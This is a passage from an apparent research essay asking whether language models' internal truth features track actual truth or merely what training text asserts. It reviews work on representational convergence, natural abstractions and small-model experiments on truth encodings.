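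The one-to-one link can be restored for text, because Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the act of writing a sentence. Every sentence in the training data, true or false, then corresponds to an event that really happened, because somebody wrote it. The derivation applies again, but the reality the model recovers is the distribution of what people write.

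Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, worked out part of what such a distribution contains. In their simplest version, each speaker has a set of beliefs and picks at random among all the sentences that are true according to those beliefs. They prove that sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

In other words, a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Let x be "John has at least two cats" and y be "John has at least one cat". Everyone who would say x also accepts y, so the two probabilities are equal. But a speaker who has just said y is less likely to say x next than to repeat y, because someone who thinks John has exactly one cat could repeat y but would never say x. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative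 and brief.

A perfect language model could therefore learn one part of meaning from text alone, namely which statements follow from which. But the equation holds for any mix of beliefs, as long as every possible set of beliefs has some probability. If believers in the 10% myth outnumbered everyone else by a thousand to one, the test would return the same entailments. Merrill and colleagues note that their speakers only have to say what they believe, not what is objectively true.

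Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to keep the biases in their training data but exaggerate them less, so that the models' biases "more accurately reflect the data's biases". They also expect larger models to make fewer false statements, if future training data is a sufficiently complete and diverse set of measurements. A large collection of opinions about the brain would not meet that condition.

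### Three pressures towards convergence

The derivation describes where training might end. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures to explain why models would get there, and each could in principle push models towards representing either reality or just the training data.

Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that perform more tasks should have less room to differ. Huh and colleagues connect this to reality by treating more data as a better sample of the world. In their notation, a model that reduces its average error on a dataset also reduces its average error on "reality". For a language model, however, more text is a better sample of *text*. Its tasks include predicting a thermometer reading and predicting the next sentence from someone who believes that people use only 10% of their brains, so a representation that serves both tasks has to cover the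 temperature and the myth.

The essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* extends this objection to every kind of data. Satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed and pointed at things they found interesting, so combining these kinds of data gives a wider view of the world as people measure it. This seems right about which parts of the world get into the data. The objection is weaker when applied to truth, because the designer of a thermometer doesn't decide what the temperature is.

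Model capacity doesn't favour either side. A larger model can represent more functions, so it is more likely to come close to the one that does best on the training objective, if a single best one exists. For a language model, that objective is at first to predict text.

Simplicity is the pressure most likely to favour truth over belief. Neural networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues argue that larger networks do so more strongly. One set of facts can explain why millions of writers agree, whereas mistakes vary. Huh and colleagues add that the laws of nature are probably simple. The essay replies that this assumes simplicity leads to truth. Text poses a more specific problem because the model has to predict the mistakes too. A simple account of a corpus full of brain myths still has to include the myths.

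Representations can also match for reasons unrelated to these pressures. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies pairs of networks whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. The two networks receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs, with the same labels. Almost all weight settings that minimise the error give representations that don't match, because multiplying a layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. But the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, acts as a small penalty on steep gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the settings that minimise this penalty all have the same representation, up to rotation and scale.

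The competing solutions all compute the same function, so neither capacity nor simplicity can explain the choice between them. The networks also have only one task, so the need to solve many tasks can't explain it either. The proof covers a very simplified network, and weight decay, a common training technique, is enough to break the match. Still, it shows that perfect similarity can come from the training algorithm. The theorem also doesn't require the labels to be correct, so two networks that learned from the same systematic mistakes would match just as perfectly.

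### Matching because the data match

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* (2025) gives a more general argument that derives convergence from Bayesian learning, without assuming the idealised world. Each training example multiplies the odds between two candidate settings of a model by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that example. If one setting's log-probability is higher by an average of 0.01 per example, after 1,000 examples the odds shift in its favour by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With enough data, almost all of the probability concentrates on the settings that best approximate the data distribution. Models flexible enough to fit that distribution then learn the same function and, according to the argument, similar representations. The paper also proves a "disunion theorem", under which models that differ in how well they can approximate the distribution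 learn distinct representations.

This supports the rival explanation at least as well as the truth explanation, because the distribution is that of the training data. If a third of the passages about brain capacity endorse the 10% myth, the best-fitting model will predict an endorsement a third of the time. Two models can match because they both fit that distribution perfectly, regardless of the facts about the brain.

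Models that compute nearly the same function also need not have similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider models that compute the probability of each output from a dot product, as most language models do in their final step. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their representations use all the available dimensions, then the representations at that step differ only by an invertible linear map. But if the probabilities are only very close, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the representations can be completely different.

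The proof takes a model whose representations form one cluster for each output, then makes a second model by rearranging the clusters and moving the output vectors with them. Lengthening the output vectors brings the two models' probabilities arbitrarily close, while the arrangements stay different. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so size may help in practice even though the general guarantee fails.

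If a direction **w** separates true from false statements in one model, an invertible linear map between the models turns it into a direction that separates them in the other. But the map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a feature that is prominent in one model may be weak in the other. A search that doesn't use true/false labels could therefore find a shared truth direction in only one of the models.

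*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (October 2026) is more specific about what language models would share. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues built pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract rules but different surface rules, much as English and Polish can express the same content in different words. They worked out the best possible method of predicting the next word and compared it with trained models. In both, the representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, and they were more similar when the languages shared more rules. The same was true of models that had each learned only one of the languages.

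On this account, models converge on the abstract structure their data sources share. This structure goes well beyond surface wording, but it includes the meanings of false sentences as well as true ones. The false claim "We only use 10% of our brain" should have similar representations in English and Polish models because it means the same thing in both languages.

### Good views and poor views

The strongest theorem so far concerns joint-embedding models, which learn to give similar representations to two inputs paired in training. Balestriero and LeCun published it in October 2026 in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They assume a finite world in which each kind of data is again a one-to-one rendering of the world's states. An image model and a text model train separately. Each minimises the difference between paired representations, plus a term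 that stops it from giving every input the same representation.

If the pairs link the same states of the world in both kinds of data, the two models are solving the same problem in different notation. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the models then learn the same representation up to a rotation, if the best solution is unique up to a rotation. If the pairs differ between the two kinds of data, the size of the difference limits how far apart the representations can be.

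The outcome therefore depends on the pairs. Two people's captions for the same photograph are *good views*, in Balestriero and LeCun's term, because they share only the scene. Two fragments of one caption are bad views because they also share the writer's choice of words. A model that learns from bad views can devote part of its representation to wording, which has no counterpart in an image.

Next-token prediction, the basic training method for language models, resembles learning from bad views. Its loss for a context c and the next token y is

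−h(c)·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h(c)·w_v)

where h(c) is the representation of the context and w_v is a vector for each possible token v. The first term pulls the context towards the token that followed it, and the second stops everything from collapsing together. The pairs are thus a piece of text and its own continuation, which share an author and a style. Two separate descriptions of a scene come together only indirectly, through chains of contexts that happen to have the same next word, and such chains need enormous amounts of text. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models come to resemble vision models mostly through scale. They describe this part as a heuristic reading, because next-token prediction doesn't meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

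They tested the prediction by training text models of the same size on the same texts. On the original benchmark of 1,024 Wikipedia images, the good-view model had a ten-neighbour score of 0.184 with DINOv2, compared with 0.111 for the model trained on next-token prediction. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times the size of the good-view model, scored 0.154. A good-view model trained on 21.6 million samples scored about the same as a next-token model trained on 900 million.

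The comparison with large language models is less impressive than it looks. Somebody has to know which texts describe the same scene, and in these experiments an image-captioning system wrote two of the three texts for each image. That system had learned from images paired with text, so information about images got into the training data. In a smaller test where paraphrases replaced those captions, the score was 0.060 instead of 0.107. The comparison between training methods is more reliable because they all used the same texts, although the researchers tuned the settings only for the good-view model.

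The theorem also gives less reason to expect convergence on the truth of statements than on the scenes they describe. Suppose one caption of a photograph reads "The Eiffel Tower in Paris" and another reads "The Eiffel Tower in Rome". Both identify the scene, and the error comes from the second caption's writer. Under the theorem's assumptions, a perfectly trained good-view model keeps only what depends on the scene and discards whatever varies at random between descriptions. It would give the two captions the same representation, so it could have no feature that marks the second as false. In this idealised case, models that converged completely on the state of the world would not represent whether individual statements are true.

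Language models should lose less of this information, because a text and its continuation share the author's beliefs and reliability as well as a scene. The shared beliefs fit the rival explanation well. The shared reliability means that if the first half of a text is accurate, the second half usually is too. The theory suggests that language models would represent both the author's beliefs and the author's reliability, but it doesn't indicate which would be more salient.

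### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that correlation alone can't settle what a state represents. This philosophical objection would apply even if two models matched perfectly. Their example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the person mistook the horse for one. But the correlation fits equally well with a state that represents "a dog, or a horse in bad light", in which case there was no mistake.

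Measures of similarity have the same limitation, because finding a second model with the same pattern of responses to dogs and horses wouldn't help solve the puzzle. Likewise, a truth-like feature could represent "true", "believed" or "true or believed", and finding it in fifty models wouldn't rule out any of these.

Landau and Keren conclude that convergence doesn't show that models are recovering the structure of reality. Models may still be converging on something more modest, a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For a model trained on text, that includes the world, the people who describe it and their reasons for writing. This is also the reading the mathematics supports, since each of the results above concerns the statistics of the data or the way a model trains on them.

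Models could still represent truth despite this objection, but showing that they do requires a different kind of evidence. Landau and Keren's suggestion draws on theories that tie what a state represents to its function. In Nicholas Shea's version, a system's internal states can acquire content through learning if they reliably help the system succeed at something. The relevant evidence is then how later parts of the model use a feature, which researchers can study by tracing or changing the model's internal computations.

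On this account, a feature in a language model has the function of tracking belief when it helps predict what a mistaken author will write next, and of tracking a fact when it helps predict the output of a program. The same feature might do both, and it would then represent something like "true, or believed by the author", which is Fodor's puzzle again.

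## Whether truth meets the conditions for a natural abstraction

Researchers who study natural abstractions start from the world, rather than from similarities between models, and try to work out which summaries of it any capable mind would end up using. If truth were one of those summaries, we would have a reason to expect a truth feature even in models nobody has examined.

### The hypothesis in three parts

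In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it. For example, if balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon makes an observer's knowledge of their individual positions and speeds useless for prediction, and only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box still help predict what happens later.

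The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two as empirical and the third as more mathematical, though it would also need experiments.

An argument about truth needs less than the full hypothesis. The first and third claims have to hold for truth, but it wouldn't matter if "justice" were a concept only humans have. The second has to hold in a limited way. The feature must match what people mean by "true", or they couldn't use it to answer their questions. But if it simply matched what people *think* is true, they couldn't use it to find their mistakes.

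### Facts and sentences

The temperature of a gas is one of the best candidates for a natural abstraction, but the truth value of the sentence "This gas is hot" may not be one. It depends on the temperature, but also on which gas the speaker means and what temperatures English speakers count as "hot". In 2006, "Pluto is a planet" went from true to false because the International Astronomical Union changed its definition of a planet, although Pluto itself hadn't changed.

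*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a gear. An observer can estimate the gear's rotation speed and temperature from any small patch of it, and so can also estimate any mixture of the two, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. According to the hypothesis, minds use the speed and the temperature but not the mixture. So a quantity can depend entirely on natural abstractions without being one. The truth values of English sentences depend on facts and on what the words mean, but that doesn't settle whether truth values are natural abstractions.

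A general truth feature also has to work across topics. Knowing whether a sentence about a gas is true usually doesn't help predict whether a sentence about the capital of France is true, so the two don't depend on a single shared fact. True statements might instead share general properties. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a similar account of dogs, in which a summary contains what is relevant to many dogs and leaves out the details of any one dog. A summary of true statements might include that they never contradict one another and that whatever follows from them is also true. A model could represent a gas's temperature and the capital of France without forming that summary.

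### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a variable, such as the bias of a die, that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent Λ natural for the observations X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions.

Mediation: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Mediation means that the observations are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that any one observation is enough to work out Λ. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. In the exact version of the condition, ε is zero, but in practice it only has to be small.

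Temperature meets both conditions for well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any chunk gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one chunk doesn't help predict the motion in another.

A single roll of a die gives little evidence about the die's bias, so *Calculating natural latents via resampling* splits 1,000 rolls into two groups of 500. Each group gives roughly the same estimate of the bias, which makes the bias approximately a natural latent for the two groups.

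Some sets of observations have no natural latent. Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined from either one alone, and the two are independent once that quantity is known.

### When one model's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to work out when two minds must share a concept. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same data. They agree on how to divide the data into two observations and on the probability of every outcome. Each model also has a latent that makes the two observations independent. The models can otherwise be completely different.

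The theorem is that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Alice's latent can be recovered from either observation alone, so it is part of the information the two observations share. All of that shared information has to pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent must contain Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either the first observation or the second as his latent, since either choice makes the observations independent. For Alice's guarantee to cover both cases, each observation must determine her latent by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

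The guarantee runs one way, since Bob's latent may contain extra information that Alice's lacks. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation with an error of ε_med, and Alice's satisfies redundancy with an error of ε_red, then Bob's determines Alice's to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch predicts which side came up more often in the first with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias must determine the majority side to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

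Other parts of the approximate theory are less settled. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in an earlier result about redrawing a latent at random given the observations. It proves a replacement that uses a different measure of approximation error.

### Ten copies of one chronicle

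Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to a collection of texts, so the following example and its numbers are invented for the purpose.

Let F be the season in which a medieval battle took place, with spring and autumn equally likely. One chronicle, S, names the right season with probability 0.8. Ten later documents each repeat what the chronicle says with probability 0.95, and their copying errors are independent. The documents form two groups of five.

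What the chronicle says (S) is very nearly a natural latent for the two groups. Given S, the documents differ only by independent copying errors, so mediation holds exactly. Five documents leave only about 0.007 bits of uncertainty about S, so redundancy nearly holds. By the theorem, any other model that predicts the documents correctly and has a latent that makes the two groups independent must contain S to within about 0.014 bits.

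The season of the battle meets neither condition. If the battle took place in spring, each document says "spring" with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If the documents were independent given F, the probability that two of them both say "spring" would be 0.77², or about 0.59. It is actually about 0.72, because they share the chronicle's mistakes. The season also fails the redundancy condition, since any number of documents leaves at least 0.72 bits of uncertainty about F.

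One document gives the right season 77% of the time, and ten give it just under 80% of the time. A million documents would do no better than 80%, because they would reveal exactly what the chronicle records, and the chronicle is wrong one time in five.

Suppose that Alice's model of these documents includes the battle, the chronicle and the copies, while Bob's includes only the chronicle and the copies. The two models give every set of documents exactly the same probability, so nothing in the documents would lead a model to represent the battle. The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob share S, but two such models could match perfectly on S and both be wrong about the season.

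### Evidence that bypasses the chronicle

Now suppose archaeologists take ten pollen samples from the battlefield. Each indicates the right season with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent of the other samples and of the chronicle.

If a single sample contradicts the chronicle, the sample has about a 69% chance of being right (odds of 9 to 4), no matter how many documents copy the chronicle. Ten samples combined with the documents give the right season about 99.96% of the time.

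Leaving out F now makes a model's predictions worse. Two pollen samples agree with each other 82% of the time, but a model that used only S would predict agreement about 62% of the time, because it couldn't account for what the samples have in common when the chronicle is wrong. A model therefore needs something equivalent to F to predict the samples well.

The natural latent depends on which observations are in the two groups:

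| First group | Second group | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 documents | 5 documents | What the chronicle says (S) |
| 5 samples | 5 samples | The season of the battle (F) |
| 5 documents, 5 samples | 5 documents, 5 samples | S and F together |
| 10 documents | 10 samples | None |

The mixed groups are the closest to real training data, which contains both copied claims and independent evidence. Each group reveals S and F to within about 0.05 bits in total, so a capable model should represent both. But the theorem applies to the pair as a whole and doesn't separate the fact from the report of it. Chan and colleagues raise this as a general gap in the theory, which defines all the redundant information at once without dividing it into individual concepts. Wentworth had described the same problem a year earlier in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (eliciting latent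 knowledge), where the summary of a video would mix a diamond with the wall behind it and the lighting.

If the documents are in one group and the samples in the other, neither S nor F qualifies, even though the world and the evidence are the same as before. The samples leave at least 0.72 bits of uncertainty about S, and the documents leave at least as much about F.

This is an instance of another criticism by Chan and colleagues, that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. In their example, two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right, so each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in those terms the redundant information disappears.

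Wentworth answers that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. This seems reasonable for gases and gears. The equivalent of locality in a training corpus is less clear, since a document's neighbours might be those that share its topic, publisher or source.

### Reasons to expect a truth feature

The best reason to expect models to represent facts is that facts have many separate effects. If a bridge is closed, buses take another route, drivers complain and a nearby café loses customers. If a report of the closure is false, people copy it and some who believe it may change their plans, but the buses still cross. So real events tend to resemble the case with pollen samples, while mistaken reports tend to resemble the case with only documents.

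Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons why systems that make predictions might represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it suits a system with unreliable inputs. They offer these as intuitive expectations and don't prove them.

These reasons apply most directly to particular facts, such as the closure of the bridge. Extending them to a general truth feature requires a further argument. A model is trained on claims about many topics, and in each case, representing whether the claim is true can improve its predictions. A single feature for "this claim is true" could serve every topic in place of a separate mechanism for each. That seems plausible for a model with limited capacity, but this only gives us a reason to look for the feature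 and doesn't show that it exists.

Truth has some logical structure that popular belief lacks. Suppose one person accepts two claims, p and q, while a second accepts only p and a third accepts only q. A majority accepts each claim, but only one person accepts "p and q". A feature that tracked majority belief would mark both claims as true and their combination as false, which a truth feature could never do. Consistency can therefore rule out some human-belief features, but not one that tracks a single consistent writer or textbooks whose editors have removed the contradictions.

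It is less certain that prediction requires the truth when the truth is hidden. In the diamond example, *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* supposes that a model must predict the camera's video, and that someone has put a screen showing a fake diamond in front of the camera. Part of the analysis is encouraging. If the real diamond has a tiny flaw that the fake one lacks, seeing the flaw in early frames gives no information about later ones, so the two diamonds are separate natural abstractions even though both look like "the diamond" to a person watching.

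But an efficient model may never compute whether the real diamond is still there, since it only has to predict the picture on the screen. In that case, the model contains no hidden answer to find. Wentworth suggested in 2022 that researchers could calculate the answer themselves from what the model has learned about how objects move, but no method for this existed then.

Likewise, a language model that predicts an essay about an obscure myth may never work out whether the myth is true.

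### Do different minds need the same concepts?

Human cultures and academic fields often divide up the world differently, even though people's brains are very similar. Some traditional navigators in the Pacific track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Anthropologists who were used to maps struggled to understand this method, and some thought the third island was an emergency harbour. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero.

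The hypothesis allows for part of this, because it doesn't require every mind to use every natural abstraction. Chan and colleagues note that someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but can learn it from very few examples. A concept that people can learn quickly may be natural even if most of them never need it. On this view, the number zero is a natural abstraction that some cultures had not yet needed.

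Differences in how people define concepts affect which sentences are true mainly in borderline cases. Two cultures that draw the line between "hill" and "mountain" in different places will disagree about some sentences, even if they agree on every height. A model's truth feature could then be accurate under one set of definitions and wrong under another. This limit isn't very worrying, since most of the questions for which people would want a truth feature, such as whether a program has a security flaw, don't depend on the exact boundary of a definition.

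A more serious objection is that concepts depend on a mind's goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) describes a game in which a player can turn each pixel on a 6-by-6 grid black or white. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so a short program for this player needs the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Another scores points for a white rim and a black centre, so a short program for that player needs "rim" and "centre" instead. A player with plenty of memory needs neither pair, because it can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels.

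Harwood concludes that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. They need similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals to form the same concepts. With these conditions added, the natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth accepts that the surroundings must be similar but rejects most of the other conditions. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, yet they developed concepts for both as their capabilities grew. Narrow systems may use different subsets of the natural abstractions, whereas general ones need nearly all of them. A mind can avoid natural abstractions only by simulating everything in detail, which is correct but takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using concepts that don't fit the world, which leads to mistakes. If capable,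 general systems with different goals still failed to share concepts, Wentworth would count that as evidence against the hypothesis.

This reply is fairly convincing for concepts such as temperature, but less so for truth, because a language model can correctly predict a false sentence.

Another commenter on Harwood's essay points out that if both players shared one grid, each would need the other's categories to predict its moves. Language models are in much the same position, because they predict what people write. Learning the human concept of truth should help them do this, since people reason with it and argue about it, but learning what people believe should help just as much. Chan and colleagues allow human-made things such as cars to be natural abstractions, and a widespread belief could qualify on the same grounds, because it leaves traces in millions of texts. Showing that a feature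 is a natural abstraction therefore wouldn't establish whether it represents truth or human belief.

This dispute matters in practice because people hope to use the concepts they find in models. *Convergence of abstractions* treats it as good news for AI safety if the environment largely determines which abstractions a system forms, because people could then hope to find a concept they want in a model and build on it. The chronicle example suggests that this hope depends on whether the environment determines the concept they want. A language model's environment is its training data, and if the data contain only copies of one source, they determine a concept of what the source says rather than a concept of truth.

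### What a trained network actually stores

Even if truth met every condition, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that a neural network has a truth feature that anyone could find. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem yet showed that training selects natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell's later result doesn't show this either, because it assumes that two models already have suitable latents and derives what those latents must have in common.

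Networks also don't always learn the same representations. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks that learned a simple type of algebra differed in which representations they formed and in what order, even when they had the same architecture and received the data in the same order.

A latent can also contain information that is infeasible to extract. The theorem only guarantees that one latent is a function of another, and that function can be extremely hard to compute. Chan and colleagues give the extreme example of a one-way function, which scrambles a message so that the result still determines the message but nobody can feasibly recover it. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023 and called it the main thing he was working on.

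A probe requires a single direction, so a latent that determines the answer only in principle is of little use to it. A model could therefore contain all the facts about the brain that contradict "We only use 10% of our brain" and still have no truth direction along which that sentence is classified as false.

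## Whether training on text favours truth or any consistent account

Even if truth were a natural abstraction, a network would probably form a feature for it only if the feature helped during training. Language models are first trained to predict text, a task that does not directly reward truth. To find out when prediction alone leads a model to separate true from false, researchers have trained small models on artificial text, choosing which facts are true and how often the text misstates them.

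### How prediction can produce a truth feature

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

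Each sequence in their artificial text has the form x y x′ y′, with two subjects each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random, so each sequence is either reliable or unreliable as a whole.

Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If it checks the first pair, it can tell almost for certain whether the sequence is reliable. When there are many possible attributes, this check lowers the average prediction loss on y′ by

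H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is 1 bit if half of the sequences are reliable, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

A model with a single layer can carry out the check. It averages its representations of the subject and the attribute, then applies a learned matrix that adds what it expected and subtracts what it read. If all the weights are equal, "France, Paris" gives

Paris − Paris + France − France = 0

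where each name stands for a vector. "France, Rome" gives Paris − Rome + Italy − France, which doesn't cancel. The model then rescales every vector to the same length, a standard step called layer normalisation. After a true pair, there is little else in the vector, so the rescaling enlarges the prediction for the next attribute and makes the model more confident. It also turns a difference in length into a difference along a direction, which a probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, right after the first pair, no linear probe could separate true from false in this model without the rescaling.

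They then trained a one-layer model in full, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. The model first memorised the correct attributes, within about 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted them confidently even after a false pair. A truth direction appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. Around the same time, the model began to give correct attributes a lower probability in unreliable sequences, so the truth direction helped it predict when the text would be wrong.

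A higher ρ delayed the second phase, as expected if the benefit is smaller. The direction still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, where the text contains no errors to predict.

### Checks on real text and larger models

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled 2.1% of event mentions as "certainly false", meaning that the article presents the event as not having happened. Two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This shows that non-events cluster, but it doesn't show that false claims do, because an article can accurately report that a meeting was cancelled.

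The training result carries over better. The team trained small standard transformers on pairs of English sentences about real facts, with both sentences true or both false. The same two phases appeared, and by the end a probe separated true from false almost perfectly. However, each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction would work across topics, as a general truth feature must.

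Existing language models also behave partly as the hypothesis predicts. When asked which language someone speaks, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. In the false case, adding a vector from the average representation of false sentences to the average representation of true ones tended to raise the probability again.

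In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, recall and the truth signal grew together:

| Training step | Facts recalled | Probe's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The phases overlapped much more than in the small model, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation created the separation. They present their circuit as one plausible mechanism among several. I give more weight to the incentive they identify than to the circuit, because the incentive applies to any model that predicts text of mixed reliability.

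### A frequent falsehood counts as true

In this artificial world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. If 99% of the sequences about France gave its capital as Lyon, and the rest gave a random city, occasionally Paris, the mathematics would be the same with Lyon in place of Paris. The model would form the same direction, and "France, Paris" would fall on the false side of it.

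The mechanism therefore explains how a model could learn to represent whether a statement agrees with most of its training text. Statements that agree with most of the text may often be true, but a feature that tracks this agreement is also one version of the human-belief feature.

Real errors also differ from random ones, because people who are wrong about something are often wrong in the same way. Suppose the unreliable writers all followed a second fixed list of attributes, as supporters of a rival theory might. Knowing which group wrote the first statement would again save H₂(ρ) bits in predicting the second. If the two groups were equally common, the prediction loss would not indicate which was correct.

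### Random errors and rule-based errors

*Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a similar case with worked solutions to maths problems in arithmetic, factorising, equations and derivatives. The main models had 3.5 to 86 million parameters. In one type of training text, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as a changed sign. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem. For example, a × b became a × (b − 1), so 10 × 5 was always 40.

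Krestnikov's explanation relies on the fact that a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. A few rules can summarise correct mathematics, while each random error has to be stored separately, so compression should favour correct solutions over random errors. It should not favour them over errors that follow a rule, because a false rule can be as short as the true one.

The first results fit this. With equal amounts of correct and incorrect training text, the smallest models gave the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one in 83% of pairs when the errors were random, but in only 47% when the errors followed a rule.

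The 83% turned out to be misleading. Suppose half of the training solutions to a problem give the right answer, and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer then wins every pairwise comparison only because it is more frequent than any single wrong answer.

In the revised version, *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, Krestnikov instead compares the right answer with all the possible wrong answers combined, so a model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. On this measure, the 86-million-parameter models scored 59.0%. On the older measure, pairwise comparison, the same models scored 87.4%, which exaggerated their lead over 50% about fourfold. The revised version doesn't establish the effect in the smaller models, though its measure tends to understate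 preferences when there are many possible wrong answers. Krestnikov also replicated the effect in models of 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters that had trained for less than half a pass through the data.

The remaining preference for right answers is modest, but their frequency in the training text doesn't fully explain it. When the text contained four random wrong solutions for every right one, the right answer received 36% of the probability, compared with its 20% share of the text. That result comes from only two training runs.

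The finding about rule-based errors needs no such correction, because each problem has only one wrong answer. With equal amounts of correct and incorrect text, the models preferred the correct solution in 47% to 53% of pairs, at every size from 3.5 to 86 million parameters. In the smallest models, frequency then decided the outcome:

| Correct solutions in the training text | Pairs in which the model preferred the correct one |
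|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2% |
| 40% | 27.8% |
| 30% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 9.6% |

The errors in the false account had to be predictable, but the account didn't have to be logically consistent. In another test, addition always gave a result one too high and subtraction one two too low, so subtracting a number no longer undid adding it. The models still preferred the correct solution in only 49% of pairs.

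In some of the training text, Krestnikov included observations that contradicted the false calculations. For example, a calculation would predict 40 items and a count would then find 50. This didn't restore a clear preference for correct mathematics. The false rule was always wrong in a consistent way, so a model could learn the discrepancy as another rule.

Checks with irregular results seemed to work better. Some solutions included a verification step, such as substituting an answer back into its equation, where the false rule left a different and hard-to-predict remainder each time. With this check, the smallest models preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, compared with 44% for the same tasks without it. The figure fell to about 61% in the largest of these models. Krestnikov hasn't repeated this test with the improved measure, so both the increase with the check and the decline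 with model size are uncertain.

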